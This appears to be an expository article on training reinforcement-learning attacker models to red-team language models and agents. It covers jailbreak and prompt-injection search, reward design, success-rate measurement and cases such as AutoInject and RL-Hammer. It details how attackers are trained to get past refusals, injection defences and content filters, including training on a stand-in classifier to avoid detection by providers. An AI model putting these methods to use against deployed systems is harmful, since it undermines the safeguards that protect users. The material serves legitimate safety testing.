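# Reinforcement-learning attackers for red-teaming language models

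## Searching for prompts that make a model fail

A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that has learned, by trial and error, to write inputs that make another language model misbehave. Testers build such attackers for red teaming, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The misbehaviour might be an insult, a private phone number, instructions for a crime, or an email that an assistant sends on a stranger's orders. Skilled people are very good at finding such failures by hand, but their time is expensive and they try only the attacks they think of. Training a second language model to find these failures goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

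### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get output that the developer has trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, document or email, and the model reads that text during the user's task and follows it as an instruction. The user is innocent and often the victim. NIST traces this weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as one run of text. The model therefore cannot reliably distinguish a planted command from material it should only read.

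People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST calls both attacks "prompt injection", "direct" when the user writes the offending text and "indirect" when a third party does, and the software developer Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer and an injection as an outsider working against the user. This distinction is more useful for a tester because it determines what the search controls and what counts as a failure. A search for jailbreaks controls the user's message and usually looks for forbidden content in the reply, while a search for injections controls only a passage inside somebody else's document and often looks for an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message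 to the wrong person.

### A source of prompts, a target and a judge

Every automated search has a source of prompts, a target, and a judge. The source proposes a prompt, x, and the target, the model or system under test, returns a response, y. The judge then gives the pair a score, r(x, y). In the simplest case the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, though many judges return a number in between. An adversarial prompt is an x whose response the judge counts as a failure. If the source is a language model trained to propose prompts, it is called the attacker.

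The judge can be almost anything that turns text into a number. Perez and colleagues give the examples of a classifier trained to recognise offensive replies and a short Python function that checks for a social security number. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a software benchmark for this kind of attacker, allows a composite judge, with one detector for hate speech in the reply and another for gibberish in the prompt. Some testers use a large language model with written scoring instructions.

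Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge that flags responses from the success criterion it stands in for, which is what the tester cares about. The criterion might be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy. Testers can rarely get such a ruling for each of a hundred thousand responses, so they use the judge, and any figure they report directly measures what the judge flagged.

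### Distributions, policies and rewards

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after it. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing the multiplication to the end of a text gives the probability of the whole text, and the probabilities of all possible texts make up the model's distribution over text. This distribution is too large to write down, but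 anyone who can run the model can sample from it as often as they like. A setting called temperature controls how far the samples stray from the most likely tokens.

The target model samples its response y to a prompt x from a distribution p(y | x), so it may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Each prompt therefore has some probability of making the target fail, and a tester who sends it once sees only one sample.

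When a language model writes prompts, they also come from a distribution, which reinforcement learning can change. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward is a number that scores the action's outcome. Training makes actions that earned more reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual way to apply these terms to language models. The prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the model is already a policy before this training begins. Zheng and colleagues instead treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation.

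With an attacker everything moves along by one place. Its own starting text is a short instruction or a few opening words; what it produces is x, the prompt for the target; and the reward is the judge's score once the target has replied. Writing π for the attacker's policy, training tries to raise the average

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from π and y drawn from p(y | x).

This average does not reward variety, so a policy that produced the same reliable prompt every time would score as high as any other, and higher than most.

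### What the tester can see

How one can search depends on how much of the target is open to inspection. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three grades of access:

- **White-box:** the tester has the architecture and the weights, can watch the internal states, and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would move the output.
- **Black-box with output probabilities:** the tester can send any input and gets back scores for the possible tokens, but sees nothing of the inside.
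- **Black-box, outputs only:** the tester sends text and gets text.

Some authors call their access to a model "black-box" even when they had its output probabilities, which carry much more information per query than a bare refusal does. NIST lists withholding these probabilities as a possible defence.

Training an attacker by reinforcement learning needs only the last and poorest grade, since the reward depends on the target's text and on nothing else about it. NIST notes that query access is enough, provided that the judge is a good one. (The tester does need the attacker's own weights, or some service that will update them, because those are what the training changes.)

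### Three ways to get adversarial prompts

The direct approach is to train an attacker. The tester starts with an ordinary language model, samples prompts from it, sends them to the target, and scores the results. The tester then adjusts the attacker to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and repeats the cycle. The trained attacker can generate new adversarial prompts on demand. Nasr and colleagues included this approach among their attacks on published defences.

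Rejection sampling draws many prompts from a generator without training it further, and keeps the ones that make the target model fail. It needs no more access than a trained attacker does, but because the generator doesn't improve, rare failures take many queries to find. If one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, finding each failure takes 10,000 queries on average.

The remaining approach needs white-box access. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A tester with access to the model's gradients can adjust these vectors directly until the target fails. The result is a soft prompt, which generally matches no text, so the tester has to convert it into a hard prompt made of real tokens, for instance by taking the nearest token at each position. This conversion can lose whatever made the soft prompt work. Nasr and colleagues call current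 gradient-based attacks unreliable for language models and generally recommend methods that work entirely in text.

Zheng and colleagues list three other methods: random search, evolutionary algorithms, and untrained language models that revise a prompt based on the target's replies. They credit these methods with high success rates but say they depend heavily on good handwritten starting prompts.

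### Attack success rates and their units

Nearly everyone compares attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, but what counts as an attempt varies. If an attacker writes 1,000 prompts, each goes to the target once, and 200 succeed, the rate is 20% per prompt. Jailbreak benchmarks more often start from a list of goals, each a forbidden request, and report the share of goals that the attack achieved, though a goal may have had one try or several hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues object to the name because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while papers mostly report a fraction of goals.

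If each try on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate how often an attack succeeds at least once if each try has a 1% chance (p = 0.01). The rate rises from 1% with one try to about 60% with 90 tries and 98% with 392, although the attack itself has not improved. The figure of 392 tries comes from a real comparison, which Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for a method that varies the target's sampling settings and 31% for a gradient-based attack called GCG, on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The first method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and GCG had only one, so the two rates can't show whether the first method is better.

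An obvious control is to repeat the plain request many times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 base prompts from an earlier benchmark, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and the smaller Llama 2 failed on 83% of goals within 50 tries. The best jailbreak in that benchmark had scored 88%, with a similar though not identical judge. However, the temperature was extreme, and some of the prompts were harmless to start with, as Chouldechova and colleagues note (one asks for tips on adult dating apps). Nguyen and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because they sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. None succeeded on a single try, but within 100 tries 50% did according to a language-model judge, or about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. An attack with a comparable budget has to beat that rate before its success can be credited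 to its method.

An attack's success rate over repeated tries also depends on how its successes are spread across goals. Suppose an attack always works on two of ten goals and never on the rest. Its success rate is 20% per try and still 20% within 49 tries. If it instead works one time in five on every goal, the rate per try is again 20%, but the rate within 49 tries is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in Llama 2. As they raised the temperature, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, except at the very top of the range, while the rate within 49 tries climbed because more goals went from having no chance of success to having a small one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the two rates as ASR@1 and ASR@N, and treats each goal's success probability as an unknown to estimate.

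Counting a goal as achieved if any of k tries succeeds suits an adversary who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires all k tries to succeed, to measure how reliable an attack is. If each try succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the success rate over five tries is 97% under the first rule and 3% under the second. Neither rate reflects how much effort the attack took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success on the first query counts the same as one on the last query of the budget.

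An attack's measured success can also depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic on three models. Its success rate was 96.0% of goals, the highest of eight attacks, under a judge that checks only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, under a language-model judge. Of 50 final responses the team examined from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

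A less crude judge can still mislead. If α is the true failure rate, the rate one should expect to observe is

(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured failure rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, only because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly missed failures on the second.

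### One failure, or the population of failures

A tester may want to know whether any prompt makes the model fail, and one good example is enough to show that one does. This is the usual question in security, where Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence that fails against any adaptive attack cannot count as robust. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise describe some red teaming as a type of "existence proof". For this purpose, an attacker can succeed rarely, or find a single prompt and only repeat it, and still be good enough. Failing to find a prompt shows very little, since a better search might have succeeded.

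Or the tester may want to know what the failing prompts look like as a population: how common they are, what subjects they concern, whether they share one cause or have twenty. A developer deciding what to repair needs this, and a single example won't provide it. The question is also incomplete as it stands. Common among which prompts? Those that real users type, those that some generator writes, and all possible strings of fifty tokens would give three different answers. Once the tester has fixed a distribution p(x), the population of failures is well defined. It consists of the same prompts, reweighted by how often each one fails:

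p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) × P(failure | x).

When test prompts are drawn from a fixed distribution, finding no failures is still informative. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, 3,000 independent draws would produce no failures only about 5% of the time, so a run with none is evidence that the rate is lower. Perez and colleagues describe such a result as evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. It applies to other distributions only as far as they resemble that one. The same limit applies to successful attacks. An attacker's 90% success rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the failure, because training deliberately moved its prompts away from ordinary ones.

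## How the attacker is trained from the target's outputs alone

A training run may consist of a few hundred cycles of sampling prompts, querying the target and scoring the responses. After each batch, the training program compares every score with a baseline, typically the attacker's current average score. It then adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts that scored above the baseline slightly more probable and those that scored below it slightly less probable.

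### The objective and its gradient

Rewarding success alone would leave the attacker free to drift into one repeated prompt, or into text that no person would write, so most designs charge it for leaving its starting point. Training then looks for attacker weights, θ, that maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the attacker from before reinforcement learning. The KL term is the average of log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)) over the prompts that the attacker writes. If the attacker now writes some prompt 100 times as often as the reference model would, that prompt costs β × log 100, or about 4.6β.

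To improve J, the tester needs its gradient with respect to θ. The reward seems to stand in the way, since it comes out of the target and the judge, and the tester may be unable to differentiate either of them. The standard way round this is the score-function gradient, also called the likelihood-ratio trick. It starts by writing the average reward as a sum over all possible prompts and responses:

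E[r(x, y)] = Σ_x Σ_y π_θ(x) p(y | x) r(x, y).

Only π_θ(x) depends on θ. A change in the attacker's weights changes which prompts go out, but it doesn't change how the target answers a given prompt or how the judge scores the answer. Differentiating therefore gives

∇E[r(x, y)] = Σ_x Σ_y ∇π_θ(x) p(y | x) r(x, y).

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many prompts, and in this form it isn't an average that one could estimate by sampling. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇ log π:

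∇E[r(x, y)] = Σ_x Σ_y π_θ(x) p(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(x) = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(x)].

The right-hand side is an average over prompts the attacker writes and responses the target gives, so the tester can estimate it from a batch of samples. For each sample, the tester needs the score r, which is a number, and ∇ log π_θ(x), which the tester computes from the attacker's weights (the log-probability of a prompt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens). The target only has to supply the responses y, because the estimate doesn't use its parameters or any derivative of p(y | x).

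Suppose the attacker can write only two prompts, A and B, and writes each half the time. A makes the target fail 30% of the time and B 10%, though the tester doesn't know this. The attacker has a single weight w, and its probability of writing A is π(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−w), so w is currently 0. The derivative of log π is then +0.5 when the attacker writes A and −0.5 when it writes B. The average of reward times derivative is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Differentiating the true average reward, 0.3π(A) + 0.1π(B), also gives 0.05. So a tester who records only which prompt was sent and whether it worked will, on average, raise w at the right rate.

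The gradient estimate from any one batch is noisy, and subtracting a well-chosen constant b, the baseline, from every reward reduces that noise. Any constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, because E[∇ log π_θ(x)] = Σ_x ∇π_θ(x), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. The KL penalty also requires nothing more from the target. The same algebra turns it into a deduction from each prompt's reward, giving r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)), and the tester computes the deduction from the attacker and its frozen copy.

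Training the attacker requires only the target's responses, so the target can be a whole system. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, train an attacker called AutoInject against agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with tools for banking, travel, email and chat. The attacker writes a piece of text, which the environment inserts into, for example, the body of an email. The agent reads the email while doing its user's task, and a program checks whether the agent made the tool call the attack was meant to cause, with the right arguments. One of the agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also protected by a commercial content filter. Methods that optimise a prompt with the target's gradients need a differentiable path from output back to input, and a filter that blocks a message or a program that sends money breaks that path. The score-function gradient doesn't require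 such a path, so it can still be used to train the attacker against these systems.

Some designs use the same gradient but need more than text from the target. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive it for an attacker that swaps a few tokens in an existing text, and they reward the attacker for each drop in the target's confidence in the right answer. This reward requires the target's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

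### A2C, PPO and GRPO

The gradient formula does not specify which baseline to subtract or how much to update the attacker from one batch. The three algorithms mostly used to train attackers differ in these two choices.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns its baseline with a second network, the critic. At every token, the critic predicts the final reward from the part of the prompt the attacker has written so far. The reward minus this prediction, called the advantage, replaces the raw reward in the gradient.

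PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets more out of each batch. Strictly speaking, the gradient estimate holds only for the policy that wrote the batch, so a tester who followed it to the letter would have to query the target again after every update. PPO makes several updates on the same batch and corrects for the mismatch with the ratio ρ, the new probability of a token divided by its probability when it was sampled. For each token it maximises

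min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and clip holds ρ between the two limits. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the attacker gains nothing more from a token in a successful prompt once that token is 1.2 times as probable as it was, and nothing more from suppressing a token in a failed prompt below 0.8 times. This keeps a lucky batch from dragging the attacker a long way. PPO normally keeps the critic.

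GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic, which saves memory, as Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, point out, and keeps PPO's clipping. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and the group supplies its own baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 prompts in a group succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful prompt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The positive advantages sum to about 6.9 and the negative ones to about −6.9. If only one of the 16 prompts succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26, so a rarer success gets more weight.

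In GRPO, the KL penalty is usually added directly to the loss, token by token. The penalty for each token is u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π_θ for that token. It is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

### When nearly every prompt fails

If none of the 16 prompts succeeds, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the 16 queries provide no training signal. Only the KL penalty still affects the attacker, pulling it back towards the reference model. A group in which all 16 succeed also provides no signal.

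Against a well-defended target, almost every group early in training contains no successful prompts. If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of success, about 1.6% of 16-prompt groups (1 − 0.999^16) contain at least one success. A group would need about 700 prompts to have an even chance.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how this share changes in training. A 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote groups of 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, with a yes-or-no reward, and trained in alternation with a much smaller target. Between the first updates and the last, the median success rate per prompt rose from 4.2% to 40.1%, and the share of groups that carried any signal rose from 39% to 89%. If the 4.2% had applied equally to all requests, about half of the groups should have contained a success at the start. The observed 39% suggests that early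 successes were concentrated on the easier requests, so the attacker learned only from those at first. Tava also skipped any update with fewer than four informative groups' worth of prompts. At a success rate of 0.1%, 96 groups would yield only one or two informative groups, so training would never begin.

GRPO learns little when the attacker rarely succeeds, as Yin and colleagues found with prompt injection. They used ordinary GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. After 15,000 training queries, the attacker succeeded on 5% of single tries, averaged over 13 benchmarks. Pasting the bare instruction into the document without an attacker succeeded on 4%. The algorithm could learn when it had successes to learn from. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it reached 61% per try against GPT-4.1-nano,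 46% against GPT-4o-mini, 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign.

Scarce successes also reduce the variety of the attacker's prompts, because GRPO reinforces whatever features the few successful ones happen to have. In Yin and colleagues' runs, the attacker's output became nearly uniform before it had found anything that worked broadly. Later batches then contained fewer new ideas, which made further discoveries even less likely.

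### Ways to get the first successes

A warm start raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. For example, the tester may fine-tune the attacker to imitate prompts that have already worked. Increasing the success rate from 0.1% to 4% raises the share of groups with at least one success from 1.6% to 48%. Training on an easier task first can also raise the success rate. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train an attacker to succeed with a single message, then train it on whole conversations.

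RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker from 2025, trains against an undefended model alongside the defended one so that it gets some reward from the first batch. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, it succeeded on 48% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 5% for plain GRPO. But it used twice as many training queries, and it succeeded on only 1% of attempts on one benchmark that instructed the model to output only the answer. Tricks that work on an undefended model may not work on a defended one.

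Graded rewards let the attacker learn from failed attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 mark each response from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the harmful goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and compute the reward as a × (c + d) / 200. A partial answer with marks of 6, 3 and 3 gets 0.18 and a refusal gets roughly 0, so rewards within a group of 16 prompts can differ usefully even if no response counts as a success. A further score for the attacker's prompt adds to the signal. One of their attackers, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, achieved none of the goals on one benchmark before training, largely because it kept refusing to write attacks. After training, it achieved 79% of them, using one message per goal.

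AutoInject gives partial credit in a different way, because a tool call either happens or doesn't. The training program keeps the best text found so far. It gives GPT-4o-mini that text and the new one, prompts it to pick the one more likely to succeed, and adds the probability that it picks the new one to the reward. The target still supplies only its behaviour. With GPT-5-nano as the target, the method succeeded on 36.6% of AgentDojo's banking cases with this comparison and 25.0% without it. With the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 97.7% and 95.1%. The comparison helps mainly where real successes are rare.

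Combining these comparison scores with GRPO can exaggerate small differences between prompts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so rescales every group to the same spread. If four prompts all fail and their comparison scores are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, they get the same advantages as prompts with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Giving the comparison score a small weight in the total reward doesn't help in such a group, because the weight cancels out. So until the first success, the attacker trains at full strength on another model's guesses about what might work, even when the scores barely differ.

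Yin and colleagues keep the yes-or-no reward but change how the algorithm uses it. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, arguing that an attacker has to move far from a general-purpose model to be useful. The bonus applies only when variety falls below a threshold, and is strongest when few prompts succeed. They also multiply the advantage of successful prompts by up to 5 when successes are rare. In their groups of 15, this would raise the advantage of a lone success from 3.7 to about 16.7 and leave the failures' advantages unchanged. With both changes, the attacker succeeded on 87% of single tries against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 57% with only the bonus and 9% with only the multiplier. The multiplier has no effect in a group without a success, which would explain why it did worse on its own.

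Another remedy is to let the attacker see the target's reply and try again within the same episode. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversational training, the attacker gets up to three turns and bases each message on the whole conversation so far. The episode ends early if a response scores above 0.9. Each turn gets its own score and becomes a separate training example, so four conversations about one goal provide up to twelve examples instead of four. A message that draws a partial answer gets credit even if the conversation makes no further progress.

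The trained attackers did better in conversation than with a single message. A 14-billion-parameter attacker achieved 79% of the goals on a held-out test set against GPT-4.1 with one message, and 90% in a conversation of up to five turns. The same model before training achieved 23% and 59%, so conversation also helps an untrained attacker, and training adds less with several turns (31 percentage points) than with one (56 points).

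Frontier developers now use attackers of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announces a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models before release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that the model sends a prompt, reads the response, then adjusts and tries again. It also reports that OpenAI trained the model by self-play reinforcement learning, in which attacker and defenders learn against each other.

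### The founding case, 2022

The experiment that started this line of work already had a warm start and a graded reward. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The chatbot was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text, with a hand-written prompt that told it to behave as a polite assistant. It was easy to attack by present standards. The attacker was a second copy of Gopher. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on conversations that people had labelled as offensive or not, and it agreed with those labels about 85% of the time.

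The team built up the attacker in stages. First came zero-shot generation, in which they asked Gopher, without giving it examples, to continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They sampled half a million different questions, and the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). For few-shot generation, they put five of the earlier questions into the list as examples, favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies. For supervised learning, they fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, in a single pass so that it wouldn't memorise them.

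Reinforcement learning with A2C then started from the supervised model, which also served as the reference model for the KL penalty. The reward was −log(1 − q), where q is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. This gave a reward of 0.7 at q = 0.5, 2.3 at q = 0.9 and 4.6 at q = 0.99, so the attacker still received some reward when the judge was unsure. An output without a question mark received −3. The training loss gave the KL penalty a weight of α and the A2C loss a weight of 1 − α, with α set to 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3. The penalty for departing from the reference model therefore had a weight of 0.67, 0.54 or 0.43 relative to the reward.

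Perez and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which finds each question's greatest overlap in word sequences with any of 1,000 others from the same source. A higher score means more repetition. For comparison, they included questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies, per question | Self-BLEU | Questions themselves offensive |
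|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, produced an attacker about as effective and as varied as the paid humans. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled the success rate and caused most of the loss of variety. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if nobody could see them tended to elicit the chatbot's worst replies.

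Ruder questions account for only part of the gain. At α = 0.3, 42.3% of the questions drew offensive replies but only 18.9% were offensive themselves, so at least 23% of all the questions drew offensive replies without being offensive.

In an appendix, Perez and colleagues repeated few-shot generation with a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, favouring the most successful examples more heavily. With no further training, this model drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, nearly the same as reinforcement learning at α = 0.4. Its questions were much more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, but more than a third of them were themselves offensive, against 13.5% for the trained attacker. Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies clearly more often only at the weaker penalties, where its questions were also the most repetitive.

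### What the training costs in queries

Perez and colleagues used half a million queries on the zero-shot questions alone, before reinforcement learning began. Recent work uses fewer. Yin and colleagues trained on 100 cases, with 15 prompts per case and ten passes over the data, for a total of 15,000 queries. They then tested the attacker on 1,700 cases, with ten prompts for each, and counted the queries that other methods needed for the same cases. PAIR and TAP are search methods that use an untrained language model to revise a prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies. PAIR does this in parallel conversations, and TAP in a branching tree. The strategy search rewrites prompts using a library of known tricks.

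| Method | Training queries | Queries per test case | Total for 1,700 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 |
| PAIR | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 |
| TAP | 0 | 48.3 | 82,110 |
| Strategy search | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 |

The trained attacker seems to need few queries per case here because its training queries are spread over 1,700 cases. On these figures, its total queries, including training, fall below PAIR's after about 440 cases. A tester with only 50 cases would use about 2,200 queries with PAIR and 15,500 to train and run an attacker. PAIR would be less effective, though, since it succeeded on 16% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, while the trained attacker succeeded on 87% of single tries.

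Chen and colleagues' AutoInject uses its queries differently. It trains from scratch on each pair of user task and injected goal, and stops when it succeeds or has used 260 queries. That is a modest number for one pair, but AgentDojo has 949 pairs, and attacking them all could take nearly 250,000 queries. Used this way, reinforcement learning is another search method, and it mainly produces a piece of text that worked. The team also tested whether such texts could be reused on new tasks. They optimised the texts on five banking tasks, with at most 260 queries each, and compared them with an RL-Hammer attacker that had trained on 114 tasks with a budget of 3,900 queries.

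Training an attacker takes more training when the target changes, because the attacker must adapt to each change. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training prompts, and the target learned to refuse the attacks during the run.

These totals exclude the judge. If the judge is a large language model, each query to the target requires at least one more call to a paid service. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 was both target and judge, and it graded the attacker's prompts as well as the responses. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 144 of AgentDojo's cases because of the cost of the calls.

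The judge also needs access to the outcome. For a chatbot, that is just the reply, but for an agent the judge must check, for example, whether an email was sent or money was moved. This is easy in a test environment but may be hard for an outsider attacking a deployed system. Because the attacker learns only from the judge's score, it can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly.

Sending thousands of hostile prompts also requires permission. A developer testing its own model has it, but a provider that limits traffic or closes suspicious accounts can stop an outsider long before the 15,000th query. One way around this is to train on a stand-in. To attack generative models, *RL-ATTACK* trains its attacker on Llama Guard 4, an inexpensive safety classifier, and sends nothing to the real targets until training is over. The trained attacker did better than its untrained version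 in all six combinations of target and judge, and better than PAIR in four. Because it had learned the classifier's weaknesses, it could exploit only those that the targets happened to share.

Finally, the tester needs an attacker whose weights can be changed, which is now much easier to obtain. Perez and colleagues froze four fifths of their attacker's layers and still had to spread the training over 128 of Google's TPU processors. The 2026 attackers mostly have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and several of the teams use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Switching off the added weights restores the reference model, so the KL penalty takes no extra memory. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker this way on one data-centre GPU.

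The attacker must also write attacks when asked, which many open models refuse to do. Using a model whose refusals have already been removed may not be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested such a version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and with single messages it achieved 22.5% of the goals against GPT-4.1. The ordinary version achieved 23.3% before reinforcement learning and 79.1% after it.

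## What the attacker is rewarded for, and how the reward misleads

Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, whether or not the target failed. The choice of score also determines how much the attacker can learn from a failed attempt and how much access to the target the tester needs.

### Four kinds of score

| Score | Signal from one attempt | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | A probability from 0 to 1, sometimes cut to yes or no | Text outputs |
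| Language-model judge with a rubric | Yes or no, or a graded mark | Text outputs |
| Programmatic check of an agent's actions | Yes or no | A record of the agent's actions |
| Probability of a chosen answer | A different number for almost every prompt, even if the target would refuse | Output probabilities |

Harm classifiers are usually small enough to run on the tester's own hardware at every training step. Perez and colleagues used the classifier's probability of harm as a graded reward. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward instead. Its attacker, DialTree, holds conversations of up to five turns and earns 1 if the classifier gives any reply a probability of harm above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

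A classifier can only recognise the kinds of harm it was trained on. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that the training data for safety classifiers contain few if any examples of malware or data theft. They warn that an attacker trained against such a classifier may learn to elicit only profanity. They instead start from a goal stated in plain language. A large model writes a rubric for that goal, and a judge applies the rubric to the target's response. The reward has three levels: low if the attacker's output is malformed, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI also generate rewards for each goal.

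A rubric lets the tester train for goals that no classifier covers, but the result depends on how well the judge applies it. In some runs the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges on 279 attack conversations labelled by two people, using F1, a score lowered by both false alarms and missed failures. Qwen3-8B scored 62%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and GPT-OSS-20B 86%. The instructions and tasks differed from those in the training runs, so the 62% doesn't carry over directly, but the 24-point gap between judges is large.

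Programmatic checks, such as AgentDojo's check for a particular tool call, leave much less to interpretation. But their signal is sparse, so Nasr and colleagues added a language model's rating from 1 to 10 for their evolutionary search.

The densest signal comes from the target's own probabilities. In *Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the tester picks a harmful answer, y\*, and the attacker writes a question, x, together with the opening of a reply, o, for the target to continue. The reward is

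r(x, o) = log p(y\* | x, o),

minus a KL penalty. If a change to the question raises the probability of y\* from one in 100 million to one in a million, the reward rises by log 100, or about 4.6. The target would still almost never give that answer, so a judge that sees only text would score both questions as failures.

To compute this reward, the tester must be able to submit an answer that the target did not write and get back the probability the target assigns to it. Du and colleagues call this access "gray-box". Some of the reinforcement-learning attacks by Nasr and colleagues needed it too, because their scores included the target's perplexity on a chosen string. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model assigns high probability to the text's tokens on average. These attacks were therefore not trained from text outputs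 alone, although the gradient formula would allow it.

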